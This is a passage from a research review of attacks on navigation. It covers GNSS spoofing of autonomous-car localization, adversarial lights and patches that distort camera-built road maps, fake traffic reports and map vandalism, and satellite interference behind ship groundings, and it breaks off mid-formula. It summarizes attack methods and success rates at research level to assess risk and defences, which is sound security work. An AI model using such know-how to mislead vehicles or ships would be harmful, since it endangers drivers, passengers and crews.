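The team also put Apollo on a small self-driving chassis and drove it at their research institute, on new roads not yet open to the public. They attacked it while it was driving straight, turning and pulling away from a standstill, at 1 to 4 metres per second (4 to 14 km/h). The vehicle left its path and struck the kerb.

This shows that a false position can pass through localization, planning and steering and lead to a real collision. The researchers didn't report the number of runs or a success rate, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. They inserted the false positions in software rather than transmitting counterfeit signals, which would have been illegal.

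The team never physically tested high-speed cruising, one of the two conditions in the paper's argument. The test chassis can't exceed 4.5 metres per second. According to the project page, the team set higher speeds aside because spoofing a fast car is difficult in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's recommendation of high-speed cruising as a time to attack.

### Work on detection in 2026

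The newest work on cars is mostly about detecting such attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the distance a car has moved according to GNSS with the distance according to its own motion sensors. A neural network tracks the difference over time, so that a slow drift can eventually trigger an alarm. On two of three sets of real driving data, it had F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 (1 is perfect) and did better than the other models tested. In the set with the higher score, it detected both attacks within four readings of their start, but two attacks are a very small sample.

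*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) addresses the concern that numerical checks of this kind may not be enough, because a capable attacker could make the false track agree with the car's real motion and with the road network. It proposes comparing the manoeuvres in the GNSS track with those seen by the camera. If the track shows a right turn while the camera shows the car going straight on, something is wrong. This should help against an attempt to send a car down the wrong street, but it would probably do less against FusionRipper, whose sideways drift of a metre or two doesn't look like a manoeuvre.

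### What the attacks assume

All these experiments skip the hardest part of the radio attack. They assume that the victim's receiver has already accepted the counterfeit signals and reports about the same accuracy as usual. A real transmitter might cause a jump in position or a loss of lock, as Tippenhauer and colleagues found in tests over a cable, and the receiver might have its own defences. The results are therefore evidence about the fusion software but provide little evidence about the receiver that supplies its position data.

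The attacker also has to be near the car. FusionRipper assumes a second vehicle that follows the victim for up to two minutes and measures the victim's position to within a few centimetres. In practice, that means another self-driving car or a vehicle with similar sensors. Shen and colleagues suggest a rival company as one possible attacker. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say that MSAF doesn't need a vehicle following the victim, but their attacker still has to track the victim's speed and heading continuously. The transmitter is a lesser obstacle. Shen and colleagues cite a 2018 study whose basic spoofer cost $223.

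Both teams attacked Apollo successfully without its source code, but both attacks are sensitive to their settings. FusionRipper's best settings were different on all six drives, and when Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran their own attack with FusionRipper's preferred settings, it failed every time. An attacker would therefore need to practice on cars of the same model. Shen and colleagues estimate that half a day of rides would be enough. This is plausible for a robotaxi that anyone can hail, but the estimate comes from recorded drives.

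The last assumption is that the software under test resembles what commercial fleets use. Apollo fits this best, because Baidu runs a taxi service with it and Shen and colleagues describe its fusion program as the only production-grade one available to the public. The other programs come from academic or open-source projects. FusionRipper had a 100% success rate against two of them, but their natural errors exceeded a metre, so random false positions also achieved the off-road goal over 95% of the time. Shen and colleagues don't know whether companies such as Waymo or GM are vulnerable. The attack doesn't apply to driver-assistance systems like Tesla's Autopilot, which follow the lane by camera and don't need a centimetre-level position on a map.

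### How far commercial vehicles rely on GNSS

A developer might reply that satellite positions hardly matter once a car can match its surroundings to a map. Waymo (2016), the American robotaxi company, made this argument early. Its software matched live sensor data to its maps and located the car to within 10 centimetres, so "we don't have to rely on GPS technology". A later description on Waymo's website says the car uses maps and sensors "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS", which leaves room for GPS to have some influence.

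A localization system can be accurate and still be vulnerable to false position signals. Apollo also matches lidar to a map, and it was accurate to about 5 centimetres in Baidu's published tests, yet FusionRipper could still shift its estimated position. The vulnerability depends on how much influence GNSS has when the map match is poor, and above all on whether the software can discard lidar in favour of GNSS. A developer could rule that out, for example by using GNSS only for a rough position at the start of a trip. Waymo's statements are compatible with such a design but don't describe one, so an outsider would need to inspect the software or see an independent test to know.

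A car that ignores GNSS also depends more on its other sensors, which have their own weaknesses. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) shone laser light at a lidar to create false points in its scans. Earlier attacks of this type often failed in cities and indoors, where scans contain many distinctive features to match, but this one succeeded there much more often. Their defence, which compares the lidar position with inertial readings, detected the attack and reduced the drift. They targeted SLAM, in which a vehicle builds its map as it goes, so the results may not carry over to cars that match scans to a stored HD map. An attacker would again need to be close by.

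The nearest thing to a test on commercial vehicles came during the 2026 war with Iran, when interference scrambled satellite positioning across the Gulf. Autogo, an Abu Dhabi robotaxi company, began commercial service on 13 March, while this was happening. In The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026), a director at Autogo's parent company says the cars check GPS against cameras and lidar, discard false signals and continue with the remaining sensors. The safety officer never touched the wheel during the reporter's ride.

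This evidence consists only of a company's statement and one uneventful trip, but it is still useful because the interference was real and the cars were carrying passengers. It would be stronger if Autogo were known to use the software that the researchers attacked. S&P Global (2025) lists Autogo as a partner of Apollo Go, Baidu's taxi service, which makes it possible that Autogo uses the software but doesn't confirm it.

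Other operators did stop some services, though apparently for a different reason. *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* (Reuters, 2026) reports that WeRide kept running in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh while its Dubai fleet was suspended. *China's Top Three Robotaxi Firms Halt Some Middle East Services* (Huang, 2026) adds that the company moved its Dubai cars into indoor car parks and that employees stayed at home for their safety. Neither report mentions navigation trouble. A month later, WeRide and Uber had launched fully driverless rides in Dubai, according to *Gulf countries roll out more autonomous taxis* (Semafor, 2026).

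Experience in the Gulf suggests that commercial robotaxis can operate through widespread interference, which often makes positions vanish or jump so far that any outlier test would reject them. In a FusionRipper attack, by contrast, the attacker follows one car, keeps its false position within a few metres of the true one, and waits for the lidar to become unreliable. None of the interference reported in the Gulf appears to have done this to a taxi.

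## Tests and incidents involving false or wrong maps

Spoofing gives a vehicle a false position on a map that may be correct. A wrong map can cause a vehicle to leave the road even when its position is accurate. Who could introduce errors into a map, and how, depends on the kind of map.

### Who can change a map

Companies make stored HD maps in advance by surveying roads with their own vehicles and having people check the lanes and signs, and they send updates to the fleet. An outsider would normally have to break into the company's computers to change a map. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier attack on map data that needed access to the servers.

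Some vehicles draw a map as they drive. Software turns images from cameras all around the car into lines that represent nearby road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. This saves much of the cost of surveying and can keep the map up to date during roadworks. Lou and colleagues list Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the companies that have adopted the technique. Anyone who can change what the cameras see, such as with a lamp or a printed board, may be able to change the map. The error usually disappears once the car has driven past, but some companies merge the maps from many cars into a shared one, where the error could last much longer.

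Consumer maps such as Google Maps, Waze and OpenStreetMap depend partly on data from their users. Phones send their positions, which the operators use to calculate traffic speeds, and people report accidents or suggest corrections to the mapped roads. Anybody with a phone or an account can contribute, and a single false entry can reach many drivers.

### Why models turn forks into straight roads

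Lou and colleagues tested two models that draw maps from camera images, MapTR and VectorMapNet, on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They compared symmetrical scenes, such as a straight road, with asymmetrical ones, such as a fork where one edge bends away and the other carries straight on. To sort the scenes, they measured the curvature $k$ of each road edge (the inverse of the bend's radius) and took the largest difference between the two sides:

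$$\Delta k = \max_t \lvert k_{\text{left}}(t) - k_{\text{right}}(t)\rvert.$$

A scene counted as asymmetrical if $\Delta k$ exceeded 0.3 and one edge was fairly straight. A vision-language model then removed scenes that met this rule only because of an irregular kerb.

Without any interference, VectorMapNet drew 60 of 100 asymmetrical scenes as symmetrical, but only 7 of 100 symmetrical scenes as asymmetrical. MapTR made these errors in 31 and 19 scenes respectively, though the article's text gives 35 instead of 31. The bias towards symmetry is therefore clear in VectorMapNet and fairly weak in MapTR.

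The training data is probably part of the cause, since only about a quarter of the training frames were asymmetrical. The models also use each road edge as a clue to the others. If something hides the start of a right turn, the model may fill the gap by copying the straight edge on the left. This can happen without an attacker. In one of the road tests, a passing vehicle blocked the view of the turn and caused the model to map a straight road.

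### Effects on planned paths

An attacker can exploit the bias by hiding a turn or making it appear too early. A hidden turn can make the planning software treat a street or car park entrance as unreachable, and an early one can lead it to plan a path over the kerb. Lou and colleagues tested both attacks on 100 asymmetrical nuScenes frames, using software to add either the glare of a roadside lamp or an adversarial patch to the pictures. They then gave the resulting MapTR maps to a standard path planner.

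*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) targets cases where a single lamp had failed to mislead the model. In those cases, another road edge that curved with the turn was still visible, and the model used it to recover the correct shape. TwinIR therefore adds a second light where this helps. It uses near-infrared light, which people barely see but many camera sensors detect. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 frames and two further models, MGMap and DAMap.

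The table gives the share of frames in which the planner could not reach at least one destination and the share in which a planned path crossed the real edge of the road. The two columns come from separate attacks.

| Interference | Model | Destination unreachable | Path crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | MapTR | 27% | 10% |
| Lamp, best of several random positions | MapTR | 34% | 22% |
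| Lamp, position chosen to exploit the bias | MapTR | 44% | 27% |
| Patch, position chosen to exploit the bias | MapTR | 44% | 21% |
| One or two infrared lights | MapTR | 55% | 30% |
| None | MGMap | 26% | 13% |
| One or two infrared lights | MGMap | 51% | 32% |
| None | DAMap | 26% | 14% |
| One or two infrared lights | DAMap | 53% | 33% |

TwinIR thus raised the rate of unsafe paths by 19 or 20 percentage points. Most of that rise was already available from a single visible lamp, which TwinIR beat by between 3 and 8 points. Nor did the lamp depend much on the symmetry bias when the aim was an unsafe path. The best of several random positions gave 22%, against 27% for the carefully chosen one, and with 100 frames a gap of five could be chance. (Lou and colleagues' abstract describes 27% as the size of the increase, but it is the rate under attack, and the increase was 17 points.)

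Even without an attack, the planner couldn't reach the destination in a quarter of the frames and crossed the road edge in a tenth of them, so it is not fit to drive a car on its own. The frames were chosen to be hard, though, and a commercial vehicle would have better software and other sensors. Adding lidar to one camera-based model weakened Lou and colleagues' attacks, but up to 27% of frames still had an unreachable destination and up to 18% had an unsafe path.

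### Searching for shadows and wet roads

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, looked for ordinary-looking conditions that cause the same kind of error as lamps and patches, which are easier to recognize as interference. Their method, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model trained on driving scenes. It converts photographs of a real scene into the model's internal code, changes the code slightly and generates new images with the same road layout. If MapTR's map gets worse, the search continues in that direction. An extra term in the calculation can steer the changes towards shadows or a wet surface and away from warped buildings.

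On 100 nuScenes scenes, the average number of road edges that MapTR found fell from 8.1 to 3.4. In 52% of the scenes, the planned path crossed an edge that MapTR had found in the original images. On another 100 scenes, the search was used to create false edges and added about two per scene. In a third of those scenes, the planned path stopped well short of its destination or swerved.

Wang and colleagues also report "unsafe" paths in 96% of scenes, but they count a path as unsafe if its calculated cost rises at all, even when it stays on the road. By the same measure, an adversarial patch that left the number of detected edges almost unchanged made 87% of paths unsafe. The 52% figure is more informative, though it also uses MapTR's own map of the original scene as the reference rather than the surveyed road.

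Standard filters did little to undo MIRAGE's changes. A median filter, which smooths away isolated specks, restored 81% of the edges that an ordinary pixel-by-pixel attack had removed, but only 36% of those that MIRAGE had removed. Two vision-language models judged 80% and 84% of the MIRAGE pictures realistic, compared with 97% or more of the real ones. The test included no human judges, who might rate the pictures differently.

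MapTR makes similar mistakes on unaltered pictures. It missed at least one road edge or lane divider in 97.5% of 6,008 ordinary samples, though usually it missed only the end of a line. When Wang and colleagues selected the samples with the worst errors, planned paths left the road in up to 28% of them. Such a search may be more useful to a manufacturer looking for weaknesses than to an attacker, who would have to recreate a particular shadow on a particular street.

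### From edited pictures to real roads

Each of the three teams also tested its method outdoors. Lou and colleagues took a test car to eight forks, splits and merges on closed roads in an industrial park. Without interference, MapTR drew seven of them correctly. With the lamp, it drew all eight as straight roads, and with a printed board, it drew seven that way. Making a turn appear early was much harder, and worked in three scenes with the lamp and two with the board. In two night-time scenes, only the road-straightening attack with the lamp worked.

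Hu and colleagues showed that infrared lights could distort the map from a real vehicle's cameras, but gave no success rate. The cameras had no infrared filter, and one that blocked this light would remove most of the effect. Wang and colleagues chalked the outlines of two MIRAGE patterns onto a private road. A lane divider disappeared from one map, and a nonexistent pedestrian crossing appeared on the other. They call this a proof of concept, which is a fair description because they tested only two drawings on one stretch of road.

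The researchers recorded pictures, ran the mapping model on them and examined its output. None of these cars used the false map to drive. A moving car would see the turn from many positions, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their interference weakens as the car passes. The researchers also knew in advance where the car would be when it took the picture.

Two tests of VAD, driving software that plans directly from camera images, gave results that are hard to reconcile. An attack by Lou and colleagues raised VAD's average path error from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. When Wang and colleagues gave VAD pictures with patches designed against a different program, MapTR, its path moved by less than half a metre on average. The two teams measured error and prepared their attacks differently, so the larger figure may apply only to an attacker who can tailor the attack to the program.

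No one has published a comparable test on a commercial map-building system. The nearest evidence is work at Tencent, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which irregular road markings misled the lane detection in Tesla's Autopilot. More varied training partly helps. After extra training on 2,471 asymmetrical frames, MapTR's rate of unreachable destinations under attack fell by up to 11 points, but its rate of unsafe paths fell by at most 3 points.

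### False traffic jams and a vandalized city name

Consumer maps are easier to test from outside because anyone can send them data. In 2014, two students at the Technion in Israel, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben-Sinai, wrote software that registered thousands of imaginary Waze users and reported them as stuck in traffic. The false jam stayed on the map for hours. Two years later, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara found in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* that a single simulated phone could report false congestion and accidents and make Waze reroute real drivers.

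The best-known demonstration used real phones. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published *Google Maps Hacks*, a performance in which Weckert pulled 99 second-hand phones slowly along nearly empty streets in a handcart. Google Maps showed the streets in red, as if they were full of queuing cars. Google's method is surely more elaborate than an average, but an average shows why this can work. With $n$ cars at speed $v$ and $m$ phones at walking speed $u$, the apparent traffic speed is

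$$\bar v = \frac{nv + mu}{n+m}.$$

Ten cars at 50 km/h and 99 phones at 4 km/h have an average speed of about 8 km/h. If the software counted phones that move together as one vehicle, the average would be about 46 km/h. But dozens of phones also move together in a full bus or a real queue. Google responded that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but could not yet identify handcarts. A false jam should disappear from the map soon after the phones leave, because live traffic maps depend on recent readings.

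Edits to the map itself can spread further. In August 2018 a vandal replaced New York City's name in OpenStreetMap with an antisemitic one. Volunteers soon reversed the change, but the false name had already entered the data of Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses, and the correction did not remove it there. On 30 August it appeared in Snapchat, the Citi Bike app and other products. Mapbox said that its software had flagged the edit but a human reviewer had made a mistake, and that it removed the name within an hour.

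An insult in place of a city's name is easy to notice, and this one was removed in an hour. A less obvious edit, such as a false one-way sign or a missing barrier, would attract far fewer complaints and could last much longer. Still, the only known harms from all these episodes are wasted time and offence, and nobody is known to have been injured.

### Deaths and damage from honest errors

Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, on the night of 30 September 2022 after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. He was on his way home through an unfamiliar neighbourhood. *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that his family sued Google in September 2023, alleging that Google Maps had directed him over the bridge. A Hickory resident had used the app's correction feature in September 2020 to warn that it was sending drivers over the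 bridge. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it was reviewing her report, but the family alleges that the company did nothing more.

These are allegations, and the map was not the only problem that night. It was dark and raining, and state troopers found no barriers or warning signs. No local or state authority maintained the bridge. The family is also suing the companies it holds responsible for the bridge and the land beside it. Either a barrier or a correct map alone would probably have saved Paxson.

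The family argues that Google could have noticed the problem without any warning, because its own traffic data would have shown no car crossing the bridge since 2013. That is a reasonable test for software to run, but it would also flag many quiet lanes that are sound, so someone would have to check the results.

Mapbox's vandalized label and the Hickory bridge show opposite risks in handling users' edits. A company that accepts edits quickly will publish some vandalism, and one that waits may leave a deadly error in place for years. It need not treat every edit alike. Suppose a report of a collapsed bridge has probability $p$ of being true, an unnecessary detour costs each driver $D$, and sending a driver towards a real gap costs $L$ on average. Routing drivers elsewhere until someone checks is worthwhile if

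$$pL > (1-p)D.$$

If $L$ is 10,000 times $D$, even a report with a one in a thousand chance of being true justifies the detour. But under such a rule, a malicious user could close a competitor's street with one report, so the check still has to follow quickly.

Less serious errors are common, and some make the local news. Pujol (2026) reports in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* that Google Maps sent drivers returning from Las Vegas onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert in November 2023. Google apologized, but an Arizona sheriff warned people about the app again in summer 2026. In *‘Man could have died’*, residents of Wingate, North Carolina, told WSOC-TV that navigation directions had sent an ambulance up a private dead-end road and that the crew reached the patient only by following a neighbour. The station's reporter found that Google still directed drivers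 along that road.

### Recalls of self-driving vehicles

The clearest official record of a map fault in a self-driving vehicle concerns an accident in Phoenix, Arizona, on 21 May 2024. An empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The car was travelling at 8 miles per hour, according to Gizmodo, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map in all 672 of its vehicles that could operate without a driver.

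Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a collision as possible only when four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
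- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The map was only partly at fault, because the car's sensors could have prevented the crash if the software had rated the pole as more dangerous. By 6 June, 16 days after the collision, Waymo's whole fleet had new software and a corrected map. Waymo could do this so quickly because it owns every car and can update them all remotely. Paxson's family says Google Maps still showed the Hickory bridge as a passable road in April 2023, more than six months after Paxson's death.

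Three later Waymo recalls involve roads that had changed since the map was made, although the published accounts do not blame the map:

- In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that could drive into floodwater on faster roads. Fox Business, in *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, reports that the temporary remedy included changes to the mapping.
- In June it recalled nearly 3,900 after more than a dozen cases in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), the cars did not recognize the signs.
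- In November it recalled 4,488 after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. With no final remedy ready, Waymo kept the cars off freeways, as Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, describes.

Highway authorities had planned the June closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have had them in its data before any car arrived. If the data don't include a closure, the car has to recognize it from cones and signs, which the cars in June failed to do.

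### Tests and incidents compared

No published investigation appears to have traced a crash to a deliberately falsified map. The deaths and collisions on record involve unintentional errors. This doesn't rule out sabotage, because an investigator who finds a road edge missing from a map has little reason to suspect it, and a lamp used to dazzle a car's camera leaves no trace at the roadside once removed. The car's stored camera images might show the glare, if anyone checked them.

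The experiments and the incidents also differ in how long the errors last. The roadside attacks affect a map for a few seconds while a car approaches, and the false jams lasted hours at most. The collapsed bridge stayed on the map for nine years. An error that misleads only one driver a week would mislead about 470 over nine years, and any of them could arrive in the dark, when a missing bridge is harder to see.

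Both the incidents and the laboratory tests suggest that a wrong map leads to an accident when no second check catches the error. In Hickory the barriers were missing, and in Phoenix the perception software gave too little weight to the pole. The laboratory planners had no second check because the researchers gave them only the false map. The tests' rates of unsafe paths are therefore likely to overstate the danger to a car that also watches for kerbs and obstacles, although the car in Phoenix still hit a pole that was in plain view.

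## Measured interference with satellite navigation, and linked accidents

Ships and aircraft broadcast the positions their receivers compute, so anyone who collects the broadcasts can look for reports that can't be true. A tanker may seem to cross 50 km of sea in a minute, sail in perfect circles or sit at an airport. Aircraft also broadcast an estimate of how accurate their position is, and a cluster of poor values suggests jamming nearby.

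Several of these signs appeared together off California on the night of 29 January 2026. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, write that seven ships approaching Long Beach radioed that they had lost GPS. One container ship's broadcast speed briefly passed 100 knots. Aircraft reported similar trouble, and fixed ground stations recorded a change in the satellite signals, all within an hour. The local harbour safety committee's minutes give a GPS test as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward think the test was at the Point Mugu Sea Range. Worldwide counts of interference at sea, by contrast, usually rely only on ships' own AIS broadcasts.

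### Finding false positions in ship tracks

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at Georgia Tech made the first global measurement of large-scale spoofing at sea (*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). They used AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025, mostly by a commercial satellite network.

A Kalman filter predicted each ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading. A position report counted as anomalous if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay on land. An episode began when at least 70% of a ship's reports in half an hour were anomalous, and ended after two hours without any anomalous reports. The team found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, less than 1% of the ships studied. The median episode lasted 40 minutes. Just over half of the affected ships had only one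 episode, and 8% had twenty or more.

A strange track from a single ship may come from a broken transponder or a crew that is hiding something, so the researchers looked for places where several ships' reported positions jumped together. They drew a line from each ship's last plausible position before an episode to its first plausible position afterwards. Grouping the points where lines from different ships crossed produced 31 zones. In 13 of them, a distinctive pattern matched outside reports of spoofing. Another 9 had a distinctive pattern but no outside reports, and the team included them in its headline figure of 22 zones with strong evidence. The remaining 9 had weaker patterns.

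In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule to newer data, collected since mid-December 2025 from receivers on land. They kept a jump only if the reported positions of at least two ships left the same area, typically within 10 km of each other, and reappeared within about 10 metres of each other. They found such jumps around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk and the Black Sea, and once in Moscow, where the vessels were probably on the river. Ships in the harbour of Haifa, Israel, appeared at Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues, using different data and methods, had found ships falsely located at the same airport a year earlier.

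Circular tracks need more careful interpretation, because a fishing boat can actually sail in a circle. The suspicious circles around Kaliningrad were smooth, and several ships appeared on the same circle. The circles that Winkel and colleagues attributed to real manoeuvres were irregular and usually belonged to one vessel.

The two studies conflict over the Gulf of Mexico, one of Georgia Tech's 9 zones without outside reports. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump at the same time, due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues treat the uniform directions as evidence of spoofing. Winkel and colleagues discard such jumps, because an error in a single coordinate would also move a ship's reported position straight along a line of latitude or longitude. The Georgia Tech team found the same jumps in public US data, so a fault at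 its commercial supplier is unlikely. But the zone around the Canary Islands had a sharp peak on the same day, and no coastal transmitter could reach both places, so a wider fault in the position data remains possible.

The evidence for the Baltic and North Sea zones, also among the 9, is probably stronger than that label suggests, since Winkel and colleagues cite earlier reports of spoofing in the Baltic.

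### Missed cases and double counting

The Georgia Tech rules miss any displacement under 5 km, any episode shorter than half an hour and any interference that affects just one ship. A slow drift of a few hundred metres towards a reef would therefore go unrecorded. heise online's *Jamming* reports that Polish researchers measured position errors of more than 35 metres in the Baltic, up from the usual 3 to 5. An error of that size matters in a narrow channel but is far below the 5 km threshold.

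Jamming is also hard to see in AIS data, because it leaves gaps instead of false tracks. Winkel and colleagues found an area of about 25 by 50 km near St Petersburg with no ship reports for three days. Interference or poor reception on shore could explain the gap. According to heise online's *Study*, interference near Kaliningrad has since shifted from spoofing to jamming. After such a shift, a count of impossible jumps in ship positions could fall even if navigation became harder.

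Aircraft data can't simply fill these gaps. The first Polish study found no correlation between interference measured at the surface and the effects seen in aircraft broadcasts. A high-flying aircraft is exposed to transmitters below a ship's horizon, but hills or buildings may shield it from a weak transmitter on the coast.

Counts can also be too high. Two ships that use the same identity number look like one ship jumping between two places. This explained why Hamburg had the highest rate of flagged vessels, 0.8%, among 22 busy ports that the Georgia Tech team checked for false alarms. A ship that passes through the same interference twice, with three normal hours in between, also counts as two episodes.

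The team's upper estimates are especially loose because they count every ship with even one anomalous report. At its peak, the Gulf of Mexico zone had 13 affected ships under the strict rule and 1,196 under the loose one. In the raw data, 36% of vessels had at least one report more than 5 km from the predicted position, so the loose counts must contain many ordinary errors.

### The main counts

The 2026 war with Iran brought the most intense interference on record for shipping. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt) gives figures from two tracking companies for the war's first days. The table lists them alongside other counts.

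| Source of the count | What it counts | Place and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymaker and colleagues | Vessels with a sustained anomaly | World, late November 2024 to early February 2025 | 2,663 |
| Windward | Vessels affected | World, second quarter of 2025 | Over 13,000 |
| Windward | Ships affected | Waters of Iran, Oman, Qatar and the UAE, 28 February 2026 | Over 1,100 |
| Lloyd's List Intelligence | Interference events | Gulf region, start of the war to 3 March 2026 | 1,735 events on 655 vessels |
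| IATA | Losses of GPS signal on aircraft | World, 2021 to 2024 | Up 220% |

The second row comes from Windward's *GPS Jamming is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*. The last row means that signal losses were 3.2 times as common in 2024 as in 2021, and it predates the war.

Windward counted 1,100 affected ships in one day, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 in four days. The companies must have used different areas or different definitions of an affected ship, since the longer period has the lower count.

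Events are harder still to compare with vessels or flights. If $N$ vehicles each spend an average of $T$ hours in an area where interference causes $\lambda$ events per vehicle per hour, the expected number of events is

$$E = N\,T\,\lambda.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 events per hour for each aircraft or ship. Under the same interference, a hundred airliners that each cross the area in an hour will record about 10 events, while a hundred tankers anchored there for a week will record about 1,680. Differences in exposure time also make the trend in the Gulf harder to interpret. Lloyd's List Intelligence saw daily events rise from 350 to 672 by 2 March, when traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was coming to a near halt. Fewer ships were passing through, but those waiting nearby were exposed for longer.

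Voluntary reports can decline even while interference continues. When ships sent fewer reports in September 2025, the EU naval centre MSCIO (2025) warned captains not to trust the low numbers, because open sources still showed disruption in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

### The grounding of the *MSC Antonia*

The best-known accident linked to spoofing is the grounding of the *MSC Antonia*, a 304-metre container ship, near Jeddah in May 2025. No official investigation report appears to be public. The sequence below comes from ship broadcasts, a naval warning and notices by insurance and claims firms.

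On 9 May, the UK's maritime reporting centre said that several ships in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference lasting for hours. The *MSC Antonia* was then approaching Jeddah, but accounts differ on where it had come from. *New Casualty*, a notice from the claims firm W.E. Cox, says it had sailed from Port Said in Egypt. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) says it was coming from Sudan. JCtrans' *MSC Antonia Grounds in Red Sea Amid Rising Concerns Over GPS Signal* notes that AIS showed a stop at Port Sudan that did not match the ship's schedule. Raymaker and colleagues found many false tracks near Port Sudan, so the spoofing may have created the apparent port call there.

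The ship's broadcast position then began to jump. One false position was about 80 km inland in Saudi Arabia, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Others were over the sea to the south. *Going dark*, by the law firm HFW, says that the crew's instruments showed the ship further south than it was. If the ship was coming down from Egypt, this error could have led the crew to turn towards Jeddah too early.

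On 10 May the ship ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, where it stayed for more than five weeks. Nobody was hurt. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that salvage and disruption cost millions of dollars.

The evidence that spoofing affected the ship is strong. Its false track followed a line of latitude that matched the false tracks of other ships in January 2025 to the fifth decimal place of a degree. One unit in that place is about 1.1 metres on the ground, so the match is unlikely to be chance. On 21 January, the reported position of a bulk carrier, the *Charmous*, had jumped onto such a line, along with those of at least 11 nearby ships.

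What the crew did with the false position is much less certain. A captain would be very unlikely to steer by a screen that showed the ship in the desert, so the inland report doesn't explain the grounding. The more plausible positions to the south might explain it, but only the voyage recorder or the crew could confirm that or show whether anyone checked the radar. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that MSC has not publicly confirmed the cause. MSC's silence is weak evidence either way, because any shipowner has a reason to be careful about naming a cyber attack. Marine policies widely exclude losses from such attacks, as the insurance broker Lockton explains in *Cyber-physical risk in the marine sector*.

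### Other accidents

Lists of such accidents, including one from GeoGarage (2026), usually add two more.

The tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025, during fighting between Israel and Iran. Both caught fire, and the coastguard evacuated the *Adalynn*'s 24 crew members. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* shows that the *Front Eagle* had suffered interference beforehand. But Lloyd's List reported that the ship's operator, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict. The UAE's energy ministry thought that one ship had probably misjudged its navigation, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025). HFW says that spoofing played no part. An analysis in Inside GNSS describes interference as a possible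 cause but also explains how two tired crews can collide when each turns to avoid the other. Interference may have added to the crews' workload, but the case that it was the main cause is weak.

The bulk carrier *Meghna Princess* struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga on 29 December 2024, but the accident did not become widely known until March. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) relays Bangladeshi press reports that interference had sent the ship off course. The interference is well documented, since the ship's AIS track includes false positions on land, but as with the *MSC Antonia*, its effect on the crew's steering is not well documented.

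A grounding three weeks after the *MSC Antonia*'s shows why that link matters. The bulk carrier *Meshka* hit a shoal between Denmark and Sweden on 31 May 2025, on its way to a Russian port in the Baltic. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026), which draws on crew interviews, a visit to the ship and its voice recordings, attributes the grounding to an electronic chart system that lacked the detailed charts for the strait and a crew that had planned a route straight across the shoal. An alarm sounded as the water became shallower, but the crew acknowledged it without acting. An analyst who knew only the date and the destination might have suspected spoofing instead.

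### How one false position spreads

Many systems on a ship besides the chart display use data from its satellite receiver. In October 2025 the naval information centre JMIC (2025) relayed reports of interference affecting electronic charts, radar plotting, AIS and distress radios. Radar measures the distance to other ships directly, but a radar display may use the satellite position to align its picture with a chart. The Royal Institute of Navigation, which surveyed 300 captains, found that even ships' clocks and speed logs can depend on the receiver, according to RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026). The institute's director told Hunt that a beacon on a sailor who fell overboard in a spoofed area would very probably send rescuers the wrong position.

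AIS carries the error to other ships. Their software uses the broadcasts to predict how close two ships will come. If $r$ is the other ship's position relative to one's own and $v$ its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time $t^*$, at a distance $d$:

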